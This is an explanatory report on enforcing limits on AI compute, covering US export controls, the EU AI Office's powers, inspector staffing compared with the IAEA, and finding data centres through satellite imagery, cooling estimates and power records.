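# Enforcing limits on AI compute: the inspectors, satellites and records a regulator needs, and how that capacity decays

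## What a regulator of AI compute has to do

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Engineers measure it by the number of arithmetic operations a job takes, or by the chips that perform them. A compute-governance regime consists of rules on AI chips, data centres or training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and the bodies that monitor and enforce those rules. For example, the United States restricts exports of AI chips, and the European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. To find breaches and act on them, a regulator needs staff, skills, equipment, records, legal powers and access to sites. Together these make up its enforcement capacity, which can shrink even while the rules stay the same.

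### Why compute is a practical object of regulation

To build a model, a developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone who holds them can copy and send abroad, but compute depends on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it keeps thousands of specialised chips busy in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, which is impossible with an algorithm that has been published. Officials can count chips and calculate the number of operations. And the chips come from very few suppliers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

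Legislators can set legal thresholds for compute because it can be counted. The EU's AI Act singles out models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting above 10²⁶. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that most treaty proposals set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

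An inspector who knows the type and number of chips and the length of a training run can estimate how much computation the run used without seeing the model. For example, one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training if it reaches 40% of its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would therefore perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, as Sastry and colleagues note, and some specialised models, such as military ones, could be dangerous without needing much of it. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle and evade. Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat a threshold as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and they cite researchers who would revise it as often as every couple of months.

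### One breach and five tasks

Suppose a law requires developers to declare every data centre that holds AI chips and to notify the regulator before any training run above 10²⁵ operations. A company declares 4,000 H100s and a run of 20 days. At the speed given above, that makes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold. But the company also has 12,000 undeclared H100s in a second building, bought through a reseller, and it trains on all 16,000. The true total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

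The case depends on the regulator receiving declarations. Without a duty to declare, inspectors who came across the second building would have found only a company with a lot of chips. The declaration gives them a statement to test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version that adds a second check. The developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the compute provider (the firm that rents out the chips) verifies the notification before giving the customer access to its machines.

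If a company leaves a second building out of its declarations, the regulator has to detect it using information the company does not control, such as the chip seller's records, electricity data, satellite pictures or a tip from an employee. When the developer rents its chips, the compute provider also has useful information. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers can tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model for its users) and can work out how much compute a customer has consumed, mostly from non-confidential information they already hold. A regulator that cannot detect anything has only the companies' own declarations, and cannot tell from those which companies are honest.

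Suppose electricity data show that a warehouse draws as much power as a data centre. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as that the building only serves finished models to customers or does ordinary cloud work. To check, someone has to go in, count the chips, read the serial numbers and copy the logs of past jobs. If the regulator has no right of entry, or nobody who can read the logs, it can only write to the company and has no way to verify the reply.

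Next, an official with legal authority has to decide whether the facts amount to a breach. The company might argue that only the main phase of training counts, and that a fifth of the operations came later, when it was refining the model. That would leave 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. The argument has some basis, since Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include compute that developers use after pre-training. Without a settled definition, a regulator with good inspectors can collect plenty of evidence and still be unable to decide whether there was a breach.

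A finding that a company broke the limit has little effect on the company until someone imposes a penalty, such as a fine, a ban on selling the model, or an end to its chip supply. If the penalty is less than what the company earned by using the extra chips, the company can treat it as a business expense.

Each of these tasks depends on the one before it, so the chance of a penalty is the product of their success rates. If detection, inspection, decision and penalty each succeed 80% of the time (invented figures again), the second building leads to a penalty in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of cases. If any one of them never succeeds, the regulator never imposes a penalty, however much it spends on the other three.

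### What US export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips and enforces the conditions. Until November 2026 its controls applied to physical chips. They restricted shipments to China and to firms headquartered there, but those firms could still rent the same chips from data centres in third countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 19 November. BIS states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is odd for a regulator's own instrument.

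A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 chips, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch. At the training speed used earlier, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so the rule covers customers well below the frontier. Linked data centres count as one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already in place, because an operator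 that later starts to serve such a customer must get authorisation at that point.

The rule relies heavily on private firms for declarations and detection. Exporters have to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. According to the interpretation in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use if the data centre will not supply the information. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, but recipients with US headquarters are exempt on condition of monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

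The rule governs who receives chips and on whose behalf the chips run. It does not limit how much compute an American developer may train with. No one can tell from its text alone how often officials catch violators.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

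Mondaq (2026) describes how a case can escalate. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it obtain access to the model and evaluate it. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it is the one that applies to the largest developers.

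These powers are better suited to examining models than to inspecting hardware. According to Mondaq, the right to inspect premises and interview people comes from a separate article, 75a, which covers AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision, such as a product that a provider builds on its own model. In the hypothetical case above, the Office could ask the company how much compute it had used, test the finished model and fine the company for a false answer. It would find it harder to enter the second building to count chips.

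The Office used its new powers within weeks. Mondaq dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers, he describes the requests in detail, including their title, and 29 August was a Saturday.

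One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The European Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the Office's informal compliance dialogues. The Commission still calls these dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice", and formal requests seem to be the next step for companies that did not take part.

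The requests are titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether companies must answer them. In cases about AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false reply. Mondaq reads Article 101 as also allowing fines for model providers that don't reply. Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool to help it learn what nobody declares. The Office may not have enough staff to follow up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged its projected staffing inadequate.

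### What exists between states

As of early December 2026, no international compute inspectorate exists. Nobody has the authority to enter data centres in several countries and check their chips against a common set of declarations.

The nearest thing to a plan is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. Its 22 original signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, ask UN member states to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews'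 *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a body of that kind within the UN, but he has left the form open to avoid losing governments with reservations about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), citing POLITICO. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and an inspectorate without the United States and China would miss most of what it was meant to inspect.

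On 9 November, governments and AI companies backed another declaration, a French text called the Paris Call, which favoured independent assessments and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. Later that month, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Those talks have yet to begin, so a system of inspections is still a long way off.

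Researchers have proposed much more than governments have adopted. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Another idea is to build verification into the chips themselves, so that rivals might not have to agree on an inspector they both trust. Experts disagree widely about whether this would work. The estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

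The United States and China also discuss AI directly. In September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

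Each government chooses what to send through an alert channel, and none of these commitments lets either side count the other's chips. The new American rule on remote access took effect on the day the two leaders met. China's foreign and commerce ministries had both said they opposed it, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) noted.

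## Inspectors: how many, with what skills and training

Researchers have sketched how a visit to a data centre might go, borrowing heavily from nuclear and chemical inspections. The number of inspectors needed depends a good deal on what they do on site, because that determines how long each visit takes.

### What happens on a visit

Inspectors checking the company from the earlier example, which declared one building with 4,000 H100s, first have to get in. Weeks of notice would give the host time to arrange escorts and protect its secrets, but also to move chips or edit logs. The IAEA has a short-notice power called complementary access, which lets inspectors into a location within 24 hours and sometimes within two hours, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The agency used it for 183 of its 3,011 field verifications in 2018, about 6%.

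An AI agreement could also copy the "challenge inspections" of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which member states can request at short notice when they suspect a breach. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists these as an option. But Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have tended not to request them when a great power backs the suspect. They would let unusual compute readings trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

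The team leader needs to know the access rules well enough to argue with the host's lawyers at the gate. The host can reasonably keep the team out of rooms that hold no AI chips, but someone has to check that those rooms hold none.

Once inside, the inspectors compare the building with its declared design. Nuclear inspectors check that the state's design information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the facility, according to a tutorial by NTI, a US non-profit. In a data centre, inspectors would look at the number of halls, the size of the transformers and cooling plant, and the cables that leave the building. If the company had declared 4,000 chips but installed cooling for 16,000, they would ask it to explain the difference. Electrical and mechanical engineers who have built or run data centres could do this work. The host may want to hide its alarms and guard posts, and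 the inspectors don't need to see them.

Inspectors then count the AI chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving each chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the declared inventory. They would also check that each chip is an approved model and look for signs of tampering. The team needs hardware technicians for this, and the host may ask them not to photograph servers it designed itself.

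Opening every server would take a long time and interrupt the company's work, so the team could check a random sample of chips instead. If one chip in twenty is missing or isn't the model declared, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of these. If one in a hundred is, the team needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

A count of chips is out of date as soon as someone moves one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would therefore have inspectors install security cameras to ensure that declared chips stay in the building. The IAEA uses cameras too, along with numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Both preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what is at a site, so inspectors can build on the last visit instead of recounting everything. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly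 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The inspectors then read the power and network records. They can estimate roughly how many operations a data centre's chips have performed from the energy that reaches it. Wasil and colleagues caution that such estimates may reveal only large violations. Power data are also a poor guide to what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise the training.

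Network records can help because a developer who trains one model in several buildings has to send a lot of data between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical limit on this traffic. Chips would be placed in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links would be enough to serve text to users but too slow for training across groups. Inspectors would then mainly check the cabling and the equipment that enforces the limit, which power and network engineers have the skills to do. They need to see traffic volumes, but the host can withhold the content and the names of its customers.

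### Checking what the chips did

Sampling the workloads is the hardest part. Under "compute accounting", as Scher and Thiergart call it, a data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run. Inspectors confirm some of the entries, and the operator must then show that the unconfirmed time is too short for a forbidden training run.

At the training speed used earlier, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. In 90 days, 4,000 chips supply 8.6 million chip-hours. To rule out a run above the threshold, the inspectors therefore have to confirm how the company used at least 1.7 million of those chip-hours, or about 20%. If the building held 16,000 chips, they would have to confirm about 80%.

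This calculation works for one building and one quarter. But a developer that can train across seven buildings could complete a run using a million unexplained chip-hours at each. A developer could also spread a run over two quarters. So somebody at headquarters has to add up the unexplained hours from different sites and visits.

A verifier can confirm an entry by rerunning part of the job and checking whether the result matches. To do this it needs the code and data, which are what the host least wants to hand over. Military and intelligence agencies may not even want to reveal what kind of task they ran. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Wasil and colleagues would give inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run, but not enough to see exactly what the chips were working on.

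One way to do this is to re-run the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Harack and colleagues would combine it with special verification hardware in the data centres under inspection. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today. An inspectorate that started now could count chips and put up cameras, but it would have to accept much of the job register without checking it or demand more access than hosts are likely to give.

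Machine-learning engineers would have to do this work, since they can tell whether a log looks like the training run it is supposed to record. Hosts can doctor logs, so the engineers also need to compare them with the power and network records. Wasil and colleagues add interviews with the developer's staff, who may know about work that never appeared in any log.

Finally, the team writes a report, which should record what the inspectors saw, where it differed from the declaration and what the host refused to show them. If the report omits the refusals, the officials who decide whether there was a breach can't distinguish a clean site from one where the inspectors saw very little. The writer needs some legal training because the company may contest every figure. The host can ask to keep trade secrets out of the published version, as long as the officials get the full one.

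### The sizing formula

A regulator can estimate the number of inspectors it needs from four inputs:

inspectors = sites × visits per site a year × inspector-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector a year

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an inspectorate visits each of 500 data centres four times a year. Each visit takes 15 inspector-days, for example five people for three days, so the total is 500 × 4 × 15 = 30,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, the inspectorate needs 300 inspectors, as well as analysts, lawyers and managers.

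All inputs matter equally in the formula. Doubling the number of sites doubles the number of inspectors needed, and so does halving the number of field days each inspector manages. In practice, the input with the least accurate estimate matters most.

The figure of 500 sites doesn't come from a count of real data centres, and any such count would depend on how small a site the rules cover. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor sites that small. Harack and colleagues assume the same in their proposals. The new US rule on remote access applies from about 750 chips.

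Companies can also change how many sites there are to inspect. If a company splits a 16,000-chip site into eight sites with 2,000 chips each, its computing power doesn't increase, but the hypothetical inspectorate has to make 32 visits a year instead of four. Visits to smaller sites may be shorter, but each still requires travel, notice and a report.

Four visits a year may also be too few. If inspectors come on four random dates, the chance that at least one visit falls within the 29-day training run calculated earlier is about 28%. With 12 visits it is about 63%, but the invented inspectorate would then need 900 inspectors. If the visits follow a fixed timetable, the company can train between them. Cameras and reliable logs help a lot because they let inspectors check the months since their last visit as well as the day they arrive.

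The inspectorate could also visit large sites more often than small ones. If it visited the 100 largest sites every month and the other 400 once a year, it would make 1,600 visits a year instead of 2,000 and need 240 inspectors. The IAEA similarly inspects more often where a state could make weapons material quickly or where the material is more sensitive (*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

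### How the IAEA compares

The IAEA reports a core group of over 275 inspectors in an undated publication whose other figures match those for 2023 and 2024. Together they spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 51 days each. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number in its title, but the IAEA is the better source on its own staff.

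In 2023 the IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications, which took a total of 14,302 days, or about 4.6 days each. In 2024, according to the IAEA, it carried out more than 3,000 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about 2.3 per site. The table applies these figures to the invented example one at a time.

| Input | Invented example | IAEA, approximate | Inspectors needed if only this input changes |
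|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 500 | 1,300 | 780 |
| Visits per site a year | 4 | 2.3 | 173 |
| Inspector-days per visit | 15 | 4.6 | 92 |
| Field days per inspector a year | 100 | 51 | 588 |

The assumed length of a visit makes the biggest difference. Using the nuclear average cuts the number of inspectors from 300 to 92. That average is probably too low for a data centre where inspectors have to examine workloads, because it includes visits to small sites and because cameras and seals reduce the work inspectors have to do in person. It may be about right if inspectors only count chips. A government negotiating a treaty therefore largely determines how many inspectors are needed when it decides what they may check.

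The assumption of 100 field days looks optimistic. IAEA inspectors manage about half that, partly because they also have desk work such as reviewing camera footage. At their rate, the hypothetical inspectorate would need almost 600 people. To free up some of its inspectors' time, the agency has authorised image-recognition software for reviewing footage at seven facilities in Canada. Sensors that send data to headquarters also save inspectors the trip to collect it.

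These averages show what the IAEA did with the staff it had, which may be less than the job required. Auditors of US export enforcement have similarly said that an agency can't work out how many staff it needs from activity counts alone.

Inspectors are also a minority of an inspectorate's staff. The IAEA had 858 safeguards staff in 2022, and about a third of them were inspectors if the number of inspectors was similar then. At that ratio, the hypothetical inspectorate with 300 inspectors would employ more than 900 people.

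*The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, 39% of the operational regular budget. That is about €620,000 per inspector, which covers laboratories, equipment and support staff as well as salaries. At the same rate, an AI compute inspectorate with 300 inspectors would cost about €187 million a year. Its costs could be quite different, though, because it wouldn't need laboratories for uranium samples but might need its own secure data centre.

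In 2022 the IAEA received €26 million for safeguards on top of its regular safeguards budget of €152 million. The agency says the regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions from member states and other partners. Members agreed to keep the agency's whole regular budget for 2026 at its 2025 level, without the 3.8% increase that would have covered higher prices. An AI inspectorate would probably depend even more on voluntary money at first, because it would have to develop most of its equipment.

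### How long training takes

New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course with ten modules. In the year to June 2025, 11 of them completed it, and another class of 11 began in March 2025. At one class of that size a year, the invented inspectorate would need about 27 years to train 300 inspectors. To train them faster, it would have to run several larger classes at once, and would first need enough experienced inspectors to teach them.

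The inspectorate would also need places to practise. The IAEA held 78 courses for its safeguards staff that year, counting repeats, and 34 of them took place outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities that member states made available. There, inspectors learn to prepare, carry out and report on a visit in a realistic setting. For AI, data-centre operators or governments would have to open working sites to trainees, though companies that don't want inspectors in their buildings are unlikely to volunteer. Otherwise, the inspectorate would have to build its own data hall.

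Many of the skills already exist in industry. Data centres employ electrical engineers and hardware technicians, who could learn the inspection rules and how to handle evidence in a six-month course. Machine-learning engineers would be harder to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could assign its few machine-learning engineers to workload checks and leave the counting to others, which is another reason not to treat the 300 inspectors in the example as interchangeable.

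Training would also go out of date faster than in older inspectorates. The OPCW still largely uses its 1997 procedures because chemical weapons haven't changed much. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so they expect inspection procedures to need constant revision. The methods for counting chips might change little, but engineers who check workloads would have to keep relearning how to recognize a training run.

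### Who should employ the inspectors

States can inspect each other, create a new organisation or borrow inspectors from an existing one. To see which option states have chosen, Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It contains 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties between 1959 and 2015.

In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In agreements among several states, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases.

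The authors give two reasons for the difference. First, mutual inspection becomes hard to organise as membership grows. Two states make one pair, but 20 states make 190 pairs, each of which would need its own arrangements. Second, a neutral body can produce findings that are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. If an American team reported hidden chips in China, or a Chinese team reported them in the United States, the host could easily accuse the inspectors of political bias.

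The data only partly support this argument. Institutions supplied the inspectors in fewer than half of the multilateral cases, so states have often found other solutions. The figures show what negotiators chose, but they don't measure whether institutional inspectors catch more violations. They also come from a quick analysis that grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

For AI, the choice of who inspects depends largely on who signs. If the first agreement covers only the United States and China, the same data suggest that the two countries would inspect each other. They might prefer this, since each would control its own inspectors and see the evidence directly. An institution makes more sense for a treaty with dozens of members, many of which couldn't afford their own machine-learning engineers.

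Mutual inspection can be very thorough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But few sites can get that much attention, since putting 30 resident inspectors at each of the 500 data centres in the invented example would take 15,000 inspectors.

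In the Uppsala data, institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a new organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Its inspectors would mainly visit sites where something looked wrong, but would also visit the largest sites routinely. This would reduce the number of visits in the sizing formula, although someone would have to follow up false alarms.

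Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't say how many staff or how large a budget their organisation would need, and they describe professional staffing as part of the work ahead. Wasil and colleagues also leave the design of an inspection body to later research. Governments that wanted to adopt either proposal would have to estimate the staff and budget themselves, starting by deciding the smallest data centre they want to inspect.

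## Finding compute without a visit: satellites, power data, chip records and informants

Before inspectors can visit an undeclared data centre, someone has to find it from outside. The smaller the building, the harder this is.

### How analysts find a data centre

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the power, chips and cost of large AI data centres from public evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search often begins with a news story, a company announcement or an existing database that gives a rough location. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land there. They recognised the buildings by their similarity to an Amazon site already identified in Indiana.

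From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's researchers tell them apart by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation on the same site. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building, and the generators stand in rows alongside. If an analyst sees only trucks and loading bays, the building is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Designs vary by country, and substations in China are often indoors, so an analyst who has only studied American sites could overlook one.

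Analysts learn more from a series of pictures than from a single one. Europe's Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images at ten metres per pixel, enough to show when builders clear the land and put up walls. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need images at 30 centimetres per pixel or finer, which they usually have to buy.

A series of images can also help check a company's announcements. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete at a data centre it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its first opening date, in the third quarter of 2025, also proved far too early.

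Some evidence is visible for only a few months. Before a data hall is roofed, an analyst may be able to estimate from its foundations how many rows of servers it will hold. A regulator that wasn't collecting images at the time can get one only if someone else took it and will sell it.

Heat can show when a site starts running, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to detect it. The drone has to fly near the site, which a foreign government may not allow.

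### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch AI's researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to features such as the number and diameter of its fans. They then estimate the power available to the computing equipment (the "IT power"):

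IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicts that these towers provide 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit gives the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 MW.

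The next step is from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

These overheads cover the rest of the server, such as memory, and the equipment that connects the servers. Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a site uses, so it infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips enter service about three months after their sale. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and the computing power of 199,000 H100s.

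Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. When Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as one based on a known number of chips, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it. This is a weak test of the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

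At Omaha, an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 either way would give a range of about 170 to 330 MW. A regulator using this method alone therefore couldn't catch a company that declared three-quarters of its real power, but it could catch one that declared 4,000 chips and was cooling 16,000 in the same building.

An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make a much larger error. Epoch AI's researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several independent sources helps catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

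### What satellites miss

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Some of the rest is missing because the researchers started with large American sites and mostly leave out any site that opened before 2024. But they say that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute.

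The undeclared building in the earlier example is far below that size. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and with the overhead factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI applies to some servers, 12,000 of them need roughly 15 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' guide mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings or in cities, without the usual outdoor equipment. Satellites alone would probably miss the undeclared building, and would be even less likely to find a network of 5,000-chip sites, each needing about 6 MW.

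Large sites are harder to disguise because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes, their chillers are too big to hide easily. One exception is Amazon's standard building, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. Once a data centre is running, little changes on the outside except the cars in the car park. A data centre used to train a new model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The user may also be unknown, because AI companies often rent compute under secret contracts.

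Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use are difficult to work out from above. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't see the chips, but thinks the images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Epoch AI's error ranges support both views. For a regulator, satellites are most useful for finding large new sites and showing that a declaration is badly wrong.

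### What it costs to look

Commercial satellite pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A regulator that wanted a monthly picture of ten square kilometres around each of 500 sites (invented figures) would need 60,000 square kilometres a year, which would cost $900,000 at the lowest price and $18 million at $300 per square kilometre. Pictures sharp enough to count fans are likely to be nearer the upper figure.

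Searching for unknown sites costs much more. Malaysia covers about 330,000 square kilometres, so photographing the whole country once would cost about $5 million at the lowest price and $99 million at $300 per square kilometre. It makes sense to search free pictures first and buy sharp ones only of places that look suspicious.

The regulator also has to pay analysts to study the images. If each of the 500 sites takes two days of an analyst's time every quarter, and an analyst works 200 days a year, the regulator needs 20 analysts (these figures are also invented). They would cost much less than the 300 inspectors in the invented inspectorate, but their experience is hard to replace. They have to recognise an air-cooled condenser, remember what a given company's buildings look like, and keep an archive that lets a successor see what changed.

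Analysts would spend much of their time on other records. In the United States, data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and capacity of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Local governments differ in what they publish, though, and in many countries analysts may find nothing online.

A picture can also be evidence of a breach if a permit limits what should be on the site. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that in 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 there in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. A satellite picture from October showed 12, and by then the company had approval for 15 permanent turbines.

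Electricity records can provide information that satellite images lack. Memphis's public utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150, which let analysts check their own estimates of the substations. A regulator with legal powers could also demand meter readings, which show how much power a site uses as well as how much it could use. But the regulator can't compel a utility in another country, and a site that generates its own power will use more than its grid meter records.

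### Who can switch the pictures off

National technical means are a state's own ways of monitoring another state from outside its borders, such as satellites and signals intelligence. A state with its own imaging satellites decides where to point them, but most governments, and probably any new international inspectorate, would have to buy images or get them from an ally.

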